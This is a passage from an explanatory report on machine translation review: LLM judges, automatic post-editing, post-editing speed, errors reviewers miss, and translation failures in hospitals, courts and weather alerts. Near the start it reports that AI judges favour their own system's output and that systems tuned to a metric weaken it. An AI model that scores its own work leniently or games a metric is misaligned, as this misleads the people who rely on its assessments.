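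Errors shared by the translation model and the judge model are harder to guard against. If both models interpret a technical term in the same wrong way, the judge will rate the translation as correct. Metzger's judges did clearly worse when they were no stronger than the translators, even though none scored its own output.

Researchers have mostly studied a related problem, whether judges favour output from their own system or maker. In *MITRA-Swarm*, the judge inside the translation system scored the system's output 1.9 to 6.8 points higher than a separate judge did, in all 12 conditions. The researchers call this self-preference, though the separate judge may simply be stricter. *M-GATE* (2026) found a much smaller preference, with judges favouring models from their own maker by 0.025 points on a scale of 1 to 5. Neither result settles whether a judge shares the errors of the model it scores,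 because an impartial judge can still miss a wrong term.

Some developers tune their translation systems to do well on a particular quality metric, which can also make that metric worse at detecting those systems' errors. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that might have been tuned this way, agreement between COMET, a widely used metric, and human ratings rose from 0.71 to 0.77. An organisation should find out which metric its translation system was tuned on and use a different one for routing. Using a judge from another company is also sensible, but that judge may have learned the same mistakes from similar data.

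### Can a second model replace light post-editing?

In automatic post-editing, a second model corrects the translation. The 2026 draft of ISO 18587 calls this "machine post-editing" and covers it in a one-page optional annex, according to the table of contents that DIN published. Since no person has corrected the result, a contract should still treat it as raw output.

At WMT in 2025, three teams entered six systems, which edited 6,000 translations in six language pairs. Lavie and colleagues report that four of the six lowered the average quality score. Only one raised it in every language pair, by an average of two points out of 100. That system had a language model translate the text again using the quality information. Another, told to correct only errors, lowered the average slightly. The largest gains were in Icelandic, where the original translations were weaker.

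Today's models are stronger than those earlier models, and the LangMark researchers got better results by adding approved examples to the prompt. But the WMT scores came from a quality estimation program, so they don't show whether the editing removed serious errors. A model that smooths a sentence without restoring a missing "not" makes the error harder for the next reader to notice.

An automatic post-editor can be useful even if it edits less well than a person, because it can process all 10,000 sentences for very little money. If it fixed half of the 200 serious errors and introduced 10 new ones, 110 would remain, compared with 80 after human review of the flagged sentences. Adding the scoring and human review afterwards, at the same success rates as before, would reduce the 110 to 44. The real number would probably be higher, because the errors the post-editor leaves are likely to be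 difficult for the scoring model too.

For now, automatic post-editing is a reasonable substitute for light human post-editing only where the raw output is already nearly good enough, as with support articles about harmless products. A buyer who wants to use it more widely should have the model and light post-editors edit the same sentences, then have bilingual evaluators count the serious errors left in each version without knowing which one the model edited.

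## Doing the review: time saved, reader satisfaction and missed errors

Buyers choose light post-editing mainly to save time, but good measurements of how much time it saves are hard to find. O'Brien says it is unclear how much longer full post-editing takes than light. Most timing experiments compare full post-editing with translation from scratch, so the best-known figures for light post-editing come from companies that sell it.

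### How much time light post-editing saves

According to tcworld, a trade magazine for technical writers, translation companies report that a light post-editor can produce up to 20,000 words a day (2,500 an hour over eight hours), compared with 2,700 a day for someone translating without machine output.

The largest set of real timings covers only full post-editing. *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) analysed 90 million words that 879 linguists translated or post-edited for one company, TranslateMedia, between January 2019 and June 2021. A second linguist revised every text. The ranges below cover the middle half of the jobs, with the industry's claim for comparison.

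| Work | Words per hour |
|---|---|
| Human translation | 330 to 820 |
| Full post-editing | 530 to 1,440 |
| Revision of a post-edited text | 1,990 to 5,540 |
| Light post-editing, as claimed | 2,500 |

The speed claimed for correcting raw output is typical of revising a text that a colleague has already corrected. Even the measured speeds are a little too high, because TranslateMedia's software left out any pause of more than two minutes, including pauses to look up a term.

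Post-editing was 66% faster than human translation on average, but the difference ranged from 130% faster for English into French to 7% slower for English into Swedish. For English into Polish, post-editing was 18% faster on average, but only because of a few extremely fast jobs. In 89% of the jobs it was about 4% slower. One of the fast jobs was recorded at 9,721 words an hour. That timing was almost certainly wrong, because the post-editor had changed about a fifth of the text, and Terribile calculates that a very fast reader could read only about 9,900 words an hour in both languages without changing anything.

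Controlled experiments show similar variation. In *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Läubli and colleagues timed translators of banking and finance texts. Machine output raised their speed from 585 to 934 words an hour for German into French, but only from 453 to 495 for German into Italian. Expert raters gave the post-edited texts about the same marks as those translated without machine output. In *DivEMT* (2022), Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues had 18 professionals translate the same English texts into six languages. The translators were between 32% (Vietnamese) and 119% (Dutch) faster when editing Google Translate output than when translating from scratch.

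Four of those 18 translators believed post-editing had slowed them down, although the logs recorded gains for everyone. People evidently judge their own speed poorly, which is another reason to be careful with figures that companies pass on to a magazine. The largest measured gains roughly double a translator's output, whereas the industry claims to multiply it by more than seven. Light post-editing should be faster than full, but it would have to be several times faster to close that gap.

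One experiment allows a rough comparison. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) had 15 professionals post-edit Czech translations of news, a lease, an audit report and technical documentation. Another 17 professionals then revised the results, along with one system's raw output that the researchers had slipped in. The post-editors had to bring the text up to the usual industry standard, while the revisers were told to fix only true errors, not matters of preference.

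On that system's output, the post-editors spent about 8.0 seconds per word and the revisers 4.0. The post-editors were unusually slow with this system, though, since they averaged about 5.8 seconds per word across all 13 translation systems. Fixing only true errors therefore took between a third and a half less time.

This is a crude estimate from an experiment designed for another purpose. The revisers still had to correct grammar and style errors that a light brief would let them leave, so actual light post-editing might save more time. But a saving of a third to a half is far more believable than the industry's figure. At 4 seconds per word, 20,000 words would take 22 hours.

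### Unnecessary changes

Editors spend some of the time that light post-editing should save on unnecessary changes. In Koponen and Salmi's study, 40% of the Finnish students' edits were unnecessary, and experienced professionals also edit more than they need to. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), Fischer and Läubli gave ten professional translators documents in which half the sentences came from a machine and half from a human translator, without revealing which was which. The translators changed the human sentences almost as much as the machine's. Some of those changes were surely needed, since human translators make mistakes too, but people whose job is to edit probably also make changes that aren't needed.

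Instructions seem to help. In the Czech experiment, Zouhar and colleagues compared each text before and after editing on a scale where 1 means no change. The system's raw output scored 0.80 after post-editing and 0.92 after revision by people who had been warned against preferential changes. The researchers did not determine whether the revisers had left the right things alone.

Visual cues can also change how much people edit. In their QE4PE experiment, Sarti and colleagues had 24 professionals post-edit the same medical abstracts and social media posts, 12 into Italian and 12 into Dutch. Some saw the plain text, and others saw highlights on words that might be wrong. The Italian editors changed 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them, while the Dutch editors changed 14% without highlights and 9% to 11% with them. The number of changes is therefore a poor guide to how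 many errors an editor has found.

Unnecessary changes can also introduce errors. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared a group of 16 subject experts with a group of four translators and linguists. Both post-edited French translations of research abstracts about language technology and had to produce text fit for a journal. Nearly a third of the experts' changes (132 of 417) were to passages that were already correct, and a quarter of those changes introduced an error. The translators and linguists changed correct passages less often (75 of 302 changes), but about a third of those changes introduced an error. This is a good argument for the rule in the worked brief that a reviewer must be able to name an error before changing the English.

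How a buyer pays can make over-editing worse. Some companies pay by edit distance, which is roughly the share of characters the post-editor changed. Terribile advises against this because it is unfair and may encourage people to over-edit on purpose. Under this method, post-editors also earn nothing for checking a sentence against the original and finding it correct, which is much of the job. In TranslateMedia's records, edit distance was not strongly related to speed.

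### What readers can judge

A light edit is supposed to be good enough for its readers, so one way to test it is to ask them. In Lynne Bowker's recipient evaluations in Canada, readers chose between a raw machine translation, a rapidly edited one, a fully edited one and a human translation. Like buyers, they knew how much each version cost and how long it took.

This is more informative than asking whether people like a translation, since almost everybody prefers the best version when there is no trade-off. But readers can only take account of faults they can see, and they can't see that a "not" is missing from the valve instruction. Their satisfaction shows that a text is readable enough, but not whether it is safe.

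Watching people use a text is a better test. In *Does post-editing increase usability?*, Castilho, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) pointed out that little was known about whether people could follow and act on raw or post-edited instructions. Castilho and O'Brien tested this in *Evaluating the Impact of Light Post-Editing on Usability* (2016), using online help articles for a spreadsheet program. They divided 15 users into three groups of five, giving one group the English original, one the raw German output and one a lightly edited German version. Each user attempted six tasks in the program.

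This method can expose a fluent but wrong instruction because users who follow it may fail the task. If the help text names the wrong menu, the user looks there and doesn't find the command. But small groups can miss errors. If an instruction misleads one user in five, there is a 33% chance that nobody in a group of five goes wrong (0.8<sup>5</sup>). If it misleads one in twenty, the chance is 77%. The test also relies on users being able to undo their mistakes, as they can in a spreadsheet. A company would need a simulator or close expert supervision to test instructions for a pressurised valve this way.

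Both usability studies date from before most translation companies replaced their older, clumsier systems with neural ones. To learn whether light post-editing helps readers of today's output, researchers would have to repeat the test, preferably with more people.

Readers who don't know the original language sometimes try to check a translation by having software translate it back. Sarti and colleagues cite an experiment by Zouhar and others in which back-translation made users more confident in the machine's output but did not improve it.

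### What professional reviewers miss

Professional reviewers miss many errors even when they can see the original. For the QE4PE experiment, Sarti and colleagues planted 13 critical errors in the translations. Six editors worked without highlights and 18 with them. The table shows how many editors caught some of the planted errors.

| Planted error | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
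| Missing negation | 3 of 6 | 7 of 18 |
| Two numbers swapped | 1 of 6 | 9 of 18 |
| Wrong number | 4 of 6 | 15 of 18 |
| Verb with the opposite meaning | 4 of 6 | 14 of 18 |
| Wrong name | 3 of 6 | 14 of 18 |
| Wrong technical term | 4 of 6 | 13 of 18 |
| All 13 errors | 44% | 60% to 63% |

The missing negation is the same kind of error as the one in the valve instruction. An English medical abstract reported no significant differences between groups of patients, but the Dutch version reported that there were significant differences. Only 10 of the 24 editors noticed this error in the Dutch and Italian versions. Highlights made no visible difference, even though 15 of the 18 editors who used them had something marked at that point. A highlight can draw attention to the words around a missing word, but it can't show which word is missing.

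Highlights helped with most of the other errors, but most of the editors thought they had not helped, and some called them a distraction.

With thirteen errors and six editors per group, the percentages are imprecise, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The editors also had no glossary or spellchecker. But they were professionals, almost all with more than two years' experience, and the result is well below the 75% in the earlier worked example on routing. If reviewers catch only 44% of serious errors, reviewing all 10,000 sentences in that example would leave 112 of the 200 serious errors instead of 50.

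In the experiment, editors tended to miss the same errors, so adding a second reviewer would help less than if they missed errors independently. All six editors who worked without highlights missed the same three wrong acronyms. On average, a pair of these editors both missed about 40% of the planted errors. If two people each caught 44% of errors independently, both would miss only 31% (0.56 × 0.56). Buyers who pay for a revision should therefore look for a second reviewer who knows different things from the first.

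The comparison by Minder and colleagues suggests that it may help if the reviewer knows the subject. The translators left 131 of 358 machine errors untouched (37%), while the experts left 68 of 353 (19%). Many of the errors were wrong technical terms, which look normal to someone outside the field.

The experts had an advantage because the researchers encouraged them to edit translations of their own abstracts, and an author knows what the text should mean without checking. The other group had only four people, including students, and every critical error that survived editing was in a single text by one of them. So the study doesn't show that engineers make better post-editors than translators. The translators' versions were more faithful to the meaning of the originals, while omissions were among the experts' most frequent errors. For an important technical text, it would make sense to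 use one engineer and one translator.

Second reviewers may also not always compare the translation with the source, as they are paid to do. At TranslateMedia, revisers worked 38% faster on average on post-edited texts than on human translations, although the required quality and the pay were the same. Terribile suggests that the post-edited texts may have been cleaner, or that some revisers took post-editing less seriously and checked it less carefully. In a quarter of these revision jobs from English into Danish, revisers worked at 10,450 words an hour or more, which is faster than Terribile's limit for reading both texts. Some of those timings are probably wrong, and stored translations that needed no attention may explain others, but some revisers may have read only the Danish.

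### Readable output and the value of a light edit

When machine output was clumsy, a light edit fixed faults that anyone could see. Current output is usually readable, and many of the remaining errors show only when someone compares it with the original, so most of the work is checking rather than correcting. If that is right, a light edit that aims only at readability removes very little risk, because it skips the comparison that would find the dangerous errors.

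Suppose 80% of the serious errors in an older system's translations make the sentence look odd, and an editor who reads only the translation fixes three quarters of those. That leaves 40% of the serious errors (1 − 0.8 × 0.75). If only 20% of a newer system's serious errors look odd, the same edit leaves 85%. An editor who compares every sentence with the original and fixes three quarters of all serious errors leaves 25% in both cases. These percentages are invented, and the newer system would make fewer errors to begin with, but they show how an editor who reads only the translation can work just as well as before and still fix a much smaller share of the serious errors.

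With older statistical systems, *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity* (Sanchez-Torron and Koehn, 2016) found that each extra point on BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely output resembles a human translation, saved 0.16 seconds per word, or about 3% to 4% of the editing time. When Zouhar and colleagues repeated the exercise with neural systems, better systems still led to fewer changes, but not reliably to less work. In *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, Yamada (2019) had students edit a neural translation of a text that earlier students had edited in an older machine version. The amount of editing differed significantly between the two, but the mental effort did not.

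The Czech experiment also included human translations, which the post-editors could not tell apart from machine output. These needed few changes, but the post-editors still spent 3.2 seconds per word on them, more than half the average for machine output. Some of that time went on changes, but much of it must have gone on reading and comparing, which would still be necessary if a buyer asked for fewer corrections.

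The best evidence that the remaining errors are hard to see comes from QE4PE, where editors who had the original but no highlights missed more than half of the planted errors. People who can't see the original do worse still, as in two experiments that Zouhar and colleagues cite, one by Mitchell and colleagues and one by Koponen and Salmi. They also cite work by Castilho and others suggesting that fluent output makes post-editing more demanding and more prone to error.

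Large improvements in output can still save time, even if small ones don't. In DivEMT, Sarti and colleagues also tested a weaker translation system, and post-editors were faster with the better one in all six languages. Readability also varied by language. The Dutch and Italian translators accepted about a quarter of Google's sentences unchanged, but the Ukrainian and Vietnamese translators accepted only about 3%. Those translations date from 2021 and today's are better, but raw output in some languages and subjects still needs visible repairs, so a traditional light edit still has some value there.

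The argument is therefore strong against ISO's "merely comprehensible" text, at least in languages that machines translate well. The TAUS version of light post-editing still removes risk because it requires accuracy, but it saves less work each year because there is less polishing to skip.

A cosmetic edit may be worse than none, because an odd word such as "leakiness" may be the only thing that prompts a reader to query the valve instruction. An organisation that lacks the resources to compare the output with the original would do better to issue it raw, labelled as unedited, and only for uses where a serious error would do little harm.

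### Checking the dangerous details

Even reviewers who compare every sentence with the original can miss about half the serious errors, so the brief should include a separate check for the kinds they miss most often.

Numbers are the easiest to check because software can list the figures in each sentence of the original and the translation and report any that differ. This check would have missed the swapped numbers in QE4PE because both figures were still there, so the software should also compare their order. A person can dismiss the false alarms that arise when the two languages arrange a sentence differently.

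Negations need more human attention. For a German manual, the reviewer could search the original for words such as "nicht", "kein", "ohne", "nur" and "außer" and check the translation of each sentence that contains one. If a manual has 150 of these sentences and each takes 10 seconds, the check takes 25 minutes. It won't find a negation the machine added to a positive sentence, so the reviewer should also search the English for the equivalent words.

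Finding errors in acronyms and technical terms depends more on knowledge than on attention. A reviewer who doesn't know what an abbreviation stands for may not see that it is wrong, however long they look. A list of approved terms helps, and so does a subject expert who can answer questions.

Highlights from a quality estimation program are worth trying for risky texts because they helped editors catch more errors, but they may slow editors down. In QE4PE, two thirds of the editors who used highlights were slower with them than without on medical abstracts, some taking twice as long, while the same proportion were faster on social media posts. Editors also need to understand that sentences without highlights still need checking. Several of the professionals concluded this after noticing errors that the program had missed.

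#### Limits on daily volume

Reviewers need enough time to make these checks. A buyer can estimate a rough daily limit from measured speeds and the five-hour daily maximum that one of Nitzke and colleagues' interviewees assumed. At TranslateMedia's typical speeds, five hours of full post-editing is 2,650 to 7,200 words. If light post-editing takes a third to a half less time, the range is roughly 4,000 to 14,400 words. The upper figure is for a fast editor working on an easy text, with the more optimistic estimate of the time saved, and it is still well below 20,000.

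A single limit for everyone would be unfair, though, because some people are simply quick. QE4PE found no clear relationship between how fast editors worked and how much they improved the text. But those editors chose their own pace, which is different from hurrying because an employer has set a target or a low rate per word. It would be better to let reviewers set their own speed below the limit.

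A buyer can also ask for the timings and look for implausibly fast ones. A person reading 200 words a minute, the lower end of the normal range that Terribile cites, can check about 6,000 words of translation an hour if they also read the original. Some people read faster, and stored translations can inflate the recorded speed. But if a supplier's records show that a reviewer checked a manual full of warnings at 8,000 words an hour, the buyer should ask how the reviewer compared the two texts.

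## Where light review is unsafe: hospitals, courts and public warnings

In the QE4PE experiment, professional editors working without highlights missed more than half of the planted critical errors. A missed error in a support article would be a nuisance, but one in a prescription or a police interview can harm someone's health or lead to their imprisonment. Light review therefore seems unsafe in hospitals, courts and emergency services.

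In nearly all the documented failures in hospitals, courts and public warnings, the translation was raw machine output that nobody who knew both languages had read. These cases are good evidence that someone needs to review such texts, but they don't show that a light review would have failed. It is more useful to ask which step went wrong. Sometimes nobody reviewed the text, or the reviewer couldn't read the language. Sometimes people used a translation for a riskier purpose than it was made for, or the reader had no way to notice the error.

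### Early studies of discharge instructions

When patients leave hospital, staff usually give them written instructions about their diagnosis, medicines and when to come back. Researchers have studied translations of these instructions more than any other kind of medical translation.

Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) used Google Translate to translate 100 sets of emergency department instructions into Spanish and Chinese (*Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*). Of the 647 sentences, 92% were accurate in Spanish and 81% in Chinese. Clinicians judged that errors in 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could do significant harm. One doctor had written "Hold the kidney medicine", meaning the patient should stop taking it for now. The Chinese version told the patient to keep taking it, and the clinicians rated that error life-threatening.

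A patient reads the whole sheet, so the rate per sentence understates the risk. The sheets averaged six or seven sentences. If harmful errors were spread randomly across sentences, about 14% of the Spanish sheets and 41% of the Chinese ones would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster in badly written sheets, which would make the true shares lower. In the Chinese sheets, potentially harmful errors were more common in sentences about medication (16%) than in those explaining a diagnosis or test result (5%).

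Some of the translation errors came from mistakes in the English text. A doctor who meant "low back strain" typed "low back stain", and the software translated it as a spot on the patient's back. An English speaker would have guessed what the doctor meant. When sentences with spelling or grammar mistakes were translated into Chinese, a quarter of the translations were potentially harmful.

Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, tested 20 common phrases in seven languages, with native speakers from outside health care as judges. The translations kept the meaning 94% of the time in Spanish but only 55% in Armenian. One Armenian translation told patients to take an anti-tank missile for pain instead of ibuprofen, an error absurd enough for any reader to notice. An error in the Chinese was more dangerous. The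 English told patients that their level of Coumadin, a blood thinner, was too high and that they should stop taking it, but the Chinese told them to stop taking soybean, which a patient could do while still taking the drug.

### Newer systems: good Spanish, uneven results elsewhere

Both of those studies are out of date because they tested older versions of Google Translate. HealthDay (2024) reported a newer study of 20 standard instructions for children's conditions, in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate performed about as well as professional translators in Spanish and Portuguese but had considerable shortcomings in Haitian Creole.

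In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to translate 100 real discharge instructions into Spanish, because what busy doctors type at the end of a shift is less tidy than standard instructions. Two doctors and two medical interpreters checked the translations for anything unacceptable. One reviewer flagged one translation over the word for "concussion", which the team later accepted as a regional variant. This is a good result, although by the sampling arithmetic for pass marks, about 3% of translations could still be unacceptable even when a sample of 100 has none.

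Kong, Fernandez and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency department instructions in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*. Both tools translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, the review *Beyond translation* gives accuracy rates of about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and about 80% for Google Translate. At most 6% of the instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error.

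The least encouraging figures come from Seattle Children's Hospital. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) tested a specialised Microsoft translation system, chosen partly because the hospital's informatics leaders worried that a language model might invent content. The researchers divided 34 real discharge instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Professional translators scored each section without knowing whether a person or the system had translated it. The table shows the share of sections with an error that could affect the patient's care.

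| Language | Machine translation | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

These figures are not comparable with Khoong's 8% of Chinese sentences, because a section contains several sentences and Martos and colleagues counted errors that would merely delay care. Some of the errors were serious, though. One translation told parents to check the position of a "test tube" before each feeding, when the English meant the child's feeding tube.

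Human translation is the benchmark for full post-editing, but 59% of the professionally translated Chinese instructions contained at least one error that could affect care. A hospital that orders "human quality" without a second check may receive instructions with similar errors.

Results for less common languages come from smaller or less representative samples. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) had three tools translate four instructions into Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate made potentially harmful errors in Albanian and Portuguese, while ChatGPT-4 made none. But each tool produced only 12 translations, and a tool that made a harmful error in one translation out of five would still have a 7% chance of making none in 12.

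Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, examined Google's translations of 1,000 medical sentences, half into Amharic and half into Tigrinya. They chose many of the sentences because they were likely to go wrong, so their error rates don't apply to ordinary text. Their examples are still a useful guide to what a reviewer should look for:

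- "Antibiotic" repeatedly became "insecticide" in Tigrinya.
- An Amharic sentence kept the dose and schedule of a drug but left out its name, amoxicillin.
- "Strict non-weight bearing" became "strict weight bearing".
- A warning to call the doctor above 5 pounds became 5 kilograms, more than twice as much.

A glossary could prevent the first error, because the system made it consistently. To catch the others, someone has to compare the two texts. Nigatu and colleagues also tried rewording the English before translation and translating through a related language. Both methods fixed some errors but introduced new ones, and neither reduced clinical risk where the translation system was poor.

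Today's models are stronger than any in these studies and probably make fewer errors. The gap between languages may be narrowing too, but a hospital can't assume that a good result in Spanish carries over to Somali. This problem is becoming pressing. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) cites a survey in which doctors were adopting AI translation faster than any other use of AI.

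#### Do the errors affect what patients understand?

*Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* (Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues, 2026) compared professional and Google translations of a booklet about treatment for myeloma, a blood cancer. The participants were 121 healthy Bengali and Sylheti speakers in London, and half read each version. An independent assessor found one critical error in the professional translation and 11 in Google's. Google turned a statement that the medicine would kill as many myeloma cells as possible into an instruction for the patient to kill them.

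The volunteers then answered questions about the purpose of the treatment, which can extend life but not cure the disease. Only 15% of those given the professional translation and 16% of those given the machine translation understood this.

The test doesn't show that the 11 errors were harmless. So few people understood either booklet that there was little room for a difference to appear, and the test was too small to rule out that either version tripled the odds of understanding. It also didn't measure whether anyone would have taken a wrong dose. But the result does show a limit to what review can achieve. Even if a hospital paid for full post-editing and a revision of this booklet, most readers would still miss its main point.

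In the second part of the study, volunteers met a doctor and a professional interpreter. They received a consent form either in English only or in English and Bengali. Of those given the bilingual form, 60% understood the purpose of the treatment, compared with 35% of those given the English-only form.

### What happens when a linguist edits the output

*Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) tested human editing directly. The researchers translated 20 real instructions from a children's hospital into six languages in three ways: raw ChatGPT-4o output, that output edited by a professional linguist, and a translation from scratch by another linguist. Forty-two linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the translations without knowing how each one was produced.

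Raters preferred the edited versions 46.5% of the time and the professional translations 28.4%. In Armenian, the raw output scored 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, the professional translation 3.6 and the edited version 3.9. Editing took 7.1 minutes per text on average, compared with 16.8 for translation.

This is the best evidence that human review can make machine translation good enough for patients, but it doesn't show whether light review is enough. Brewster and colleagues don't say whether the linguists did light or full post-editing. The texts averaged 75 words, so the linguists edited about 630 words an hour. That is near the lower end of the speeds Terribile measured for full post-editing, and far below the 2,500 claimed for light post-editing.

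The Somali results are a reason for caution. Raters had found the raw output poor in both Somali and Armenian, but the Armenian texts took 11.2 minutes each to edit and the Somali ones only 3.9. The edited Somali texts scored below the professional translations for preserving information. The editing seems to have been lighter than the raw output required, though the Somali editor may just have been quick.

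The study had only 20 texts per language, so it could also easily have missed a dangerous mistake that appears in one sheet out of 50. A hospital that wants to use light post-editing would need to count the serious errors left in several hundred edited sheets, and nobody seems to have published such a count.

### Doctors who can't read the translation

Hospitals often have no linguist available, so the doctor decides whether the translation is fit to use. According to *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025), clinicians have devised their own checks, such as having software translate the text back into English or watching the patient's reactions.

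*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested two such aids with 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. The doctors saw 28 sentences from real discharge instructions with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. The researchers had picked difficult sentences, and bilingual doctors judged 13 of the translations inadequate. After a first round without help, 35 doctors saw a back-translation of each sentence, and the other 30 saw a label from a quality estimation program, such as "The meaning of the translation is consistent with the source".

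The table shows how many doctors correctly withheld some of the bad translations.

| Subject of the sentence | Risk from the error | With back-translation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Starting two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Fluid drained from a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Avoiding ibuprofen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

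Back-translation was much better at exposing dangerous errors. The quality program gave its best label to two of the nine translations that carried moderate or greater risk, so some doctors were falsely reassured.

The labels did better on a combined measure, which rewards confident correct decisions and penalises confident wrong ones. A doctor who was always right and fully confident would score 100. The average rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the labels, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation. The labels helped doctors to accept good translations, while back-translation helped them to reject bad ones. Which matters more depends on what the patient gets if the doctor rejects the translation. Rejecting a good translation does little harm if a professional can translate the sheet within the hour, but a lot if the patient will go home with English they can't read.

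In back-translation, the software can make a mistake going into Chinese and undo it on the way back, or add a new mistake to a correct translation. The ibuprofen sentence may illustrate this weakness, and more than two thirds of the doctors would have handed it over. A doctor who suspects an error can withhold the text but needs someone who reads Chinese to correct it. Back-translation is a screening step, and a hospital shouldn't record it as a review.

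#### Experts who read both languages

Reviewers who know both the language and the subject still disagree about how bad a translation is. In *Fluent but not fail-safe*, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists at a German hospital check 310 radiology reports that DeepL, a specialised translation system, had translated into English. The radiologists rated 65% of the translations good or excellent and 11% poor or unusable. Some errors changed the diagnosis. The German "Mehrsklerosierung", which describes hardened tissue, became "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system, and a doctor reading only the English would have had no reason to question it.

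All eight radiologists rated the same 30 reports, and their agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A pass mark based on one expert's overall impression would be close to random. Seibold and colleagues found that the radiologists' corrected texts were much more alike than their ratings. This is partly because all eight started from the same translation and left most of it unchanged, so the similarity doesn't prove that they caught the same errors.

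The researchers also tested whether software could identify the reports that needed review, meaning those that at least one radiologist had rated poor or unusable. No method was clearly better than chance. Two language models did better at identifying reports that at least two radiologists had rated that way. Given one of these reports and one of the others, both chosen at random, the models would rank the worse one as riskier nearly 80% of the time. That isn't good enough to let the reports they don't flag go out unread, because one wrong word can change a diagnosis.

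### An arrest, two searches and an asylum claim

Police officers and courts have relied on raw machine translation in several documented cases. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories*, a blog post by an interpreter (rpstranslations, 2026), collects some of the best known. The cases below are old, and current systems would probably avoid most of these errors, but the failures in how people used the software could happen again with any system.

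In October 2017, police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post, as the Israeli newspaper Haaretz first reported. He had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic, which Facebook's software translated into Hebrew as "attack them". People had used bulldozers in attacks before, so the photograph made the mistranslation plausible. Police questioned him for several hours before they discovered the mistake.

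No Arabic-speaking officer had read the original, so the translation was never reviewed. Facebook provides translations so that people can follow each other's posts, and an occasional glaring mistake does little harm there, but the police used one as grounds for an arrest. An Arabic speaker could have cleared the man in a few seconds, so even the lightest bilingual check would have been enough.

A Kansas state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora the same year and used Google Translate to ask for permission to search the car. The translation, "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", is closer in meaning to "Can I look for the car?" Cruz-Zamora agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a federal court ruled that the consent had not been clear enough and excluded the evidence.

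Again, no one reviewed the translation. Neither man could notice the problem, because the trooper couldn't judge the Spanish and Cruz-Zamora couldn't know what the trooper had typed. The translation would have been good enough for asking where someone was driving, but a request to give up a constitutional right had to convey exactly what the person was agreeing to.

In December 2018, a trooper in Pennsylvania stopped Vismani Canales Carmenates and communicated through Google Translate, passing a phone back and forth. The trooper had a chance to notice the translation errors, since some long answers produced no translation and one came out as nonsense about a bear and a suitcase. The trooper still searched the luggage and the vehicle, despite having professionally translated consent forms in the patrol car. A state appeals court upheld the exclusion of the evidence in 2021.

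Errors in asylum files can be much harder to see. In April 2023, the news site Rest of World reported that a US court had denied asylum to a Pashto-speaking refugee from Afghanistan. In interviews, she had described going through an event alone, but the written statement seemed to involve other people. A translator who later examined the documents found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

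Nobody had compared the statement with the original before the judge relied on it, and the judge could not have noticed the error from the English alone, because "we" was grammatical. An editor aiming only for a comprehensible text would have left it alone, but one following the TAUS guidelines would have had to correct it. The error might have been minor in a newspaper interview, but it was critical here because asylum judges look for inconsistencies as signs of lying. A brief for such files should therefore treat pronouns, dates, family relationships and the order of events as critical details, along with the numbers and negations that belong on every list.

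### Weather alerts and other public warnings

Public warnings differ from discharge sheets because a late translation may be useless. Forecasters often issue a tornado warning only about ten minutes before the tornado arrives. Editing a 75-word warning at the speed of Brewster's linguists would take most of that time.

The US National Weather Service has used software from the company Lilt since late 2023 to translate forecasts and warnings into languages including Spanish, Chinese and Samoan. Its forecasters had previously translated them by hand, which was too much work to sustain. In April 2025, the Associated Press reported that the translations had stopped because the contract had lapsed. The service restored them within a few weeks. The AP also described a Spanish-speaking family in Kentucky who ignored a tornado alert in 2021 because they didn't understand English, but took shelter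 when it arrived in Spanish. Delaying the Spanish alert by an hour to perfect the translation would almost certainly have been worse for that family than sending it with some errors.

The solution for public warnings is to review templates beforehand, as with the standard warnings in a manual, so that the software only has to fill in the place, the time and the type of hazard. In 2023, the US Federal Communications Commission chose this approach for emergency alerts on phones, with templates in 13 languages besides English. A program can confirm that the times and places match the original before the alert goes out.

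Free text is harder because nobody has checked the translation of, for example, a sentence a forecaster adds about a particular bridge. A bilingual colleague could read such additions after they go out and issue corrections. The alert could also begin with the fixed instructions, so that readers see the safest part of the text first.

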